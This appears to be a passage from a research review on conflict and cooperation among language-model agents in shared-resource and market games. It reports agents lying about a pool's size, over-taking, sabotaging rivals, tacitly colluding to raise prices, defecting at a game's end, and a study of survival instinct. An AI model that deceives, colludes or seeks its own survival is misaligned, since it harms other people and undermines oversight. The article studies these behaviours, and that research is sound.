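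A small sacrifice would have prevented this. At first, the group needed only 1.83 kWh more each round than the reserve could replace. The agents could have closed this gap by each giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour, under 5% of what each used at night.

Self-interest alone doesn't explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same rules. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which gives electricity twelve rounds away 54% of the weight of electricity now, the users kept the reserve going. With a factor of 0.90, which reduces that weight to 28%, they drained the reserve almost exactly as Grok did. The language models behaved like the less patient users, but the researchers don't claim that the models discount the future this steeply. Poor planning or a misunderstanding of how the reserve refills could produce the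 same result.

### When one agent can take everything

In the energy study, every agent had the same access to the reserve. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent an advantage in a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. What they leave doubles after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 per round. In another version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third version, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that is left.

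An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. Suppose the three other agents take $60 between them. If the king takes the remaining $60, it earns 20 and the game ends. If it takes nothing, it earns 15 and the pool recovers. Taking nothing for twelve rounds earns the king 180, and taking everything that remains in the last round raises that to 185. As long as the others take only $60 each round, even a completely selfish king should wait until the last round.

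Few of the models did. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, out of five runs in each condition. In the last column, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
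| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 sustained under a king, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, which is close to the best selfish strategy. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed after about one round.

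The word "king" might have encouraged the models to act like tyrants in stories. Borah tested this by calling the king "Agent D" and the others "Agent A", and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

In the six models that Borah examined for lying, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. A king could do this to protect the pool, because the others might then take less. But on average, kings who could lie also took a larger share of what was left.

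Borah compares these kings with people who played a single round of the game in an earlier experiment. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took about as much as the human kings, and GPT-4o-mini's took four times as much. But the reported averages can't all be right, because they show human kings taking $18 from a pool in which the other players had left $13.

A group can also suffer when one agent is greedier than the rest, even if it has no extra power. Piatti and colleagues let four copies of GPT-4o manage a resource for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell by nearly half. In at least one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The agents under a SovSim king couldn't try this because they couldn't talk.

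### Talking to each other

When Piatti and colleagues let agents talk, overuse of the resource fell by 21%. About 62% of what the agents said was negotiation.

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate, and larger models use more per token. An agent shuts down when its energy runs out and can restart only if another agent donates some. Agents earn energy by correctly answering exam questions, which they choose from a set of twelve each round. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward, so they do better to choose different questions.

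Before choosing, each agent recommends an action to every other agent. When Hansen and colleagues removed this discussion, agents told to maximise their own energy picked the same question 21 times per run, up from 13, and agents told to maximise the group's energy did so 21 times, up from 9.

Discussion also used up energy. When the largest model was told to maximise its own energy, it stayed active for an average of 16 of the 30 rounds without discussion and 5 with it. Agents with this selfish goal also used discussion to help themselves. They sometimes asked for donations, and they sent several other agents to the same question more often than agents with the group goal did.

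Agents can also coordinate without messages if they can see each other's moves. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two copies of Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, in which firms compete by choosing quantities. Each unit earns its firm 15 minus the total quantity produced. In equilibrium, each firm chooses 5 and earns 25. If both chose 3.75, each would earn about 28, but either could earn nearly 32 by raising its quantity while the other stayed at 3.75.

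Both agents began with a quantity of 5. In the second round one cut its quantity to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent's opponent raise its quantity, the agent retaliated by raising its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the opponent backed down. This kind of conditional cooperation makes a truce stable in repeated games, but the truce can harm others. If the agents are firms selling a product, for example, their customers pay higher prices.

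In larger groups, the agents learned to cooperate if they could see what each of the others did, which an agent has to know to reward restraint and punish cheating. They behaved erratically when they could see only the total, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own earnings.

### What the prompt asks for

Yao and colleagues also tested a bidding game with the same formula as the earlier contest when decisiveness m = 1. With the prize rescaled to 100, each of two agents bids 25 in equilibrium and nets 25. In one run, the agents soon cut their bids to 5 and 10, which left them with about 28 and 57.

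But their prompt had explained how to do this. It pointed out that everyone gains if all bids fall by the same factor, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. When the prompt told agents to maximise their earnings in the current round only, they played the equilibrium. When it told them to maximise their total over several rounds without explaining how to cooperate, they changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The bidding game therefore shows that a model can carry out a cooperative strategy described in its prompt, which is easier than devising one.

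Some agents also became less cooperative as the game neared its end. In the Cournot game, an agent that had been cooperating raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round and chose the most profitable reply in the last round, when its rival could no longer retaliate. The SovSim kings that waited until the final round to take a large share followed the same logic. An agent that doesn't know when the game will end can't plan to do this, but hiding the end from the agents in the energy study didn't save the reserve.

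In the Energy Society, changing one sentence about the goal changed how agents behaved. In the standard set-up, agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any. Among agents told to maximise the group's energy, one model spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of five runs.

Most donations went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned and soon shut down again. The three smaller models all earned more energy than they used in the selfish condition, but none of the five did in the cooperative condition. The cooperative agents did badly despite their common goal because they gave energy to the members that wasted the most of it.

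### Do better models share better?

In GovSim, only the largest models of 2024 ever managed the resource well. Piatti and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between how well a model formed beliefs about other agents and how long its group lasted.

The newer studies give more mixed results. GPT-4o always sustained the pool under a SovSim king, but the newer GPT-5 never did. Borah gave six models separate tests of the skills they needed, and all six made hardly any mistakes when calculating how the pool would regrow. GPT-4o-mini also identified a sustainable amount every time, but knowing that amount didn't stop its groups from collapsing almost at once under a king.

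The energy study also had the models reason for longer in the harshest condition. Gemini's average shortfall in the reserve fell from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not change significantly.

Leibo and colleagues had found a reason why greater ability might make agents either more aggressive or more cooperative. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks attacked more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both are rewarded if they are close together when one catches it. Larger networks made these agents more cooperative, because hunting together is harder than hunting alone. In both games, greater ability helped the agents learn whichever profitable behaviour was more difficult. If this applies to language models, better ones should cooperate more when cooperation takes skill, but they should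 also be more dangerous when it takes skill to attack successfully.

### Cooperation out of habit

A model that cooperates may not be responding to its situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in groups of six, in a game where players contribute to a shared pool over several rounds. If the pool misses its target, they all lose their savings with some probability. Most of the models contributed about their fair share at every level of risk, even when the risk was zero and contributing gained them nothing.

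Other experiments used the prisoner's dilemma. *Not a Monolith* (2026) found that leading Chinese models, like Western ones, lean towards cooperation in repeated games, at least when the starting population is balanced and no agent makes mistakes. The models' behaviour depended on the lab that made them rather than the country they came from.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people. In studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated.

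These results make it risky to use language models as stand-ins for people in studies of conflict. They also make the findings of cooperation less reassuring. An agent that contributes regardless of the risk may avoid conflict in an easy game, but other agents can exploit it. And because its behaviour doesn't depend on the incentives, its cooperation in one game is weak evidence of what another model would do in the same position.

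### Greed, rivalry and attack

"Conflict" covers several kinds of behaviour in these studies. An agent may take too much for itself, compete for something that only one agent can have, or give something up to harm a rival. A group may also fail to coordinate even though none of its members wants to harm the others. The actions available to the agents determine which of these behaviours a study can detect.

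| Study | How one agent could harm another | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Remove it for a while and take the apples | Attacks |
| Piatti and colleagues | Catch too much | Overuse |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Draw too much from the reserve | Overuse |
| Borah | Take the pool or lie about its size | Overuse and deception |
| Hansen and colleagues | Choose the same question or sabotage it | Clashes, sabotage and donations |
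| Yao and colleagues | Bid more or choose a larger quantity | Bids and quantities |

The agents in GovSim, SovSim and the energy study could not attack each other, so these studies are weak evidence about aggression. The agents mostly overused resources, and much of this looks more like poor planning than greed, since it left the agents themselves worse off. For example, a king that takes $60 in the first round gains 5 immediately but gives up 165 later.

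Hansen and colleagues gave their agents a way to attack. By using 10 units of energy, an agent could sabotage a question so that nobody earned anything from it. Only one of the five models did this, four times, and only when its goal was to maximise its own energy. But a saboteur gained nothing directly and gave up its chance to answer a question that round. With twelve questions for five agents, it would have been little better off even if a rival had shut down. A selfish agent therefore had no good reason to use sabotage, so the result doesn't show that these models would hold back from an attack that would benefit them. Gathering was a harder test in this respect, because removing a rival left more apples for the attacker.

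Clashes over questions aren't a good measure of hostility either. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions, clashes among the selfish agents rose from 13 to 17 per run. But they rose even more, to 19, when larger models no longer paid extra for each token. This was because all five agents then stayed active to the end and were less careful, not because they were more hostile.

Short-sightedness makes agents more likely to overuse a shared resource but less likely to attack each other. The models that drained the energy reserve behaved as if they cared too little about the future, while in Gathering the far-sighted agents attacked more. A patient agent has a reason to preserve a resource it will need later, and also to remove a rival who will want it. In the energy study, the models had no way to remove rivals. Making language models plan further ahead might therefore protect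 a shared reserve, but it might also make attacks more likely if the models could shut each other out.

### Goals supplied by the researchers

The language-model studies are small. Many of the results come from three to ten runs per condition, and most groups were copies of a single model. The Energy Society's models had about 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two of the three models in the energy study were small, cheap versions. The strongest current systems may behave differently.

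A larger problem is that these studies hardly test instrumental convergence. In most of them, the prompt gives every agent in a group the same goal, or the same kind of goal, such as maximising its own energy. The agents are also usually scored on the resource they compete for. For example, an agent scored on the number of fish it catches has an obvious reason to want the lake. These experiments therefore show how models behave once they have a reason to compete, but not whether models with different goals would come to want the same things.

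The energy study comes closer, because its agents valued the reserve only as a means of keeping their electricity on, but they all had that same aim. The grid-world measurements of POWER varied the agents' goals but used ideal planners instead of trained models. An experiment could combine varied goals with trained models by giving language models many unrelated tasks in a world with a useful resource, such as computing time, that none of the instructions mention. It would be much better evidence if agents with different tasks still tried to secure more of the resource than they needed, and did so more when others might take it first.

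Another approach is to leave the goal out of the prompt. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a grid world where moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero, but the prompt doesn't tell it to survive. If an agent tries to stay alive anyway, that behavior must come from its training or from hints in the description of the world. Training on human writing could produce it directly, because people usually try to stay alive. To show that a model tries to survive as a means to another goal, researchers would also have to change that goal and see whether the model's efforts to survive changed too.
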